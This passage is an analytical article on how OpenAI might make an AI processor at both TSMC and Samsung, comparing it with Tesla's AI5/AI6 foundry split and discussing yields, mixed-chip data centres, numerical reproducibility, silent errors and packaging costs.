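But OpenAI's task would be harder than Tesla's. The AI5 fits within half the reticle limit, according to Tom's Hardware. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 42 percent of dies that size would work without spares, compared with 18 percent of full-size processors. The AI5 also uses LPDDR5X, a memory common in phones, instead of HBM. OpenAI would need an HBM interface on Samsung's process and the advanced packaging that HBM requires, while Tesla needs neither.

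Tesla, for example, plans to give each version of its next chip to one foundry. Samsung won the AI6 in July 2025 under the $16.5 billion contract, which runs until 2033 and initially covered about 16,000 wafers a month, according to Electrek. That is more than OpenAI's whole 10-gigawatt plan would need in an average month. Musk said in November 2025 that TSMC would make the AI6 too, but later changed the plan. Mujtaba reports in *Tesla Pulls 2nm AI Chip Production Onto US Soil* that Samsung will now make the AI6 in Texas, and TSMC will make an improved version, the AI6.5, in Arizona.

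The AI6 also shows the risk of this approach. It has slipped by about six months because of problems with Samsung's 2nm process, and volume production will not start before the last quarter of 2027. Another chip on the same process, from the Korean company DeepX, slipped from the second quarter of 2027 to the fourth. Tesla has no TSMC version of the AI6 to use in the meantime, so it will have to rely on the AI5 for longer.

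### Running two versions in one data centre

OpenAI could tolerate larger differences between the two versions than iPhone buyers did. Two people who paid the same price for an iPhone 6s could compare battery life, and neither could choose which foundry made their chip. OpenAI's customers buy answers from a model and never see the chip. If Samsung's version did 5 percent less work than TSMC's, OpenAI could count each one as 95 percent of a TSMC chip when planning capacity and deciding what to pay for it.

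OpenAI would do best to use only one version in each system. When many chips work on one model together, they often have to exchange results before any can continue, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the rest. Suppose TSMC's version ran at 1.7 gigahertz and Samsung's at 1.54, and Samsung made 30 percent of the chips. If OpenAI mixed the versions in every system of 2,048 chips, all the chips would in effect run at the lower speed, and OpenAI would lose about 9 percent of its computing power. If each system had only one version, the loss would be less than 3 percent.

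OpenAI's scheduling software, which assigns requests to systems, would then need a record of which version of the chip each system contained. It could send conversations, where a user is waiting, to the faster systems and give the slower ones work that can wait, such as summarising a batch of documents overnight. OpenAI already has to divide work between Jalapeño and Nvidia's processors, which differ far more than two versions of one chip would.

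The data centre also has to supply enough power and cooling for the hotter version. OpenAI could keep the racks interchangeable by lowering that version's clock speed to stay within the same power limit, but the chip would then do less work per second. If the racks needed different amounts of power, OpenAI and partners such as Microsoft would have to decide in advance how many of each to install at a site.

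The chip's answers should not depend on which foundry makes it. If both versions follow the same RTL and every signal arrives on time, the same operations in the same order give exactly the same numbers, even if the transistors differ. The results can change if the software divides a calculation differently, for example because one chip has fewer working slices. That can change the order of additions, which matters because a computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

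Such a difference can occasionally change which of two almost equally likely words a language model picks. Users would hardly notice, but it could slow down engineers trying to reproduce a fault. OpenAI could avoid the problem by having every chip use the same number of slices, even if some chips have more that work.

Chips that sometimes calculate wrongly without reporting an error would be a more serious problem. A circuit that barely meets its timing requirements can pass the factory's tests and fail months later, when it is hot or has begun to wear. Operators of large data centres already look for such chips by running calculations with known answers. OpenAI would have to test each version separately, because weaknesses in Samsung's process would not show up in TSMC's chips.

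### Packaging

TSMC has a clearer lead in packaging large AI processors. It says it is the only company producing packages five times the reticle limit, so the layer connecting the dies and memory would be about 4,300 square millimetres. Jalapeño's connecting layer may be about 2,200 square millimetres, or 2.6 times the limit. If so, a successor of similar size would not need TSMC's largest packages, but one with two full-size dies and twice as many memory stacks would.

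Samsung can join processors and HBM with its own 2.5D packaging, and has agreed to do so for Preferred Networks. In July it said it also planned to develop such packages with Broadcom. But neither project has yet shown that Samsung can package large AI processors in the numbers OpenAI needs. The reported plan for Samsung's Texas site includes a packaging plant, though the company has narrowed its plans for the site since it first agreed on government funding. Without the plant, OpenAI might have to send processors made in Texas to South Korea for packaging.

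A finished component would cost OpenAI about $5,000, and a packaging failure could waste its working processor and six stacks of scarce memory. If 95 percent of Samsung's packages worked and 99 percent of TSMC's did, the extra failures would add about $210 to the cost of each good Samsung component, nearly as much as the cheaper wafer could save. Samsung's experience with its own HBM4 could help it find the cause of such failures, since it would have made the memory, the base die, the processor and the package.
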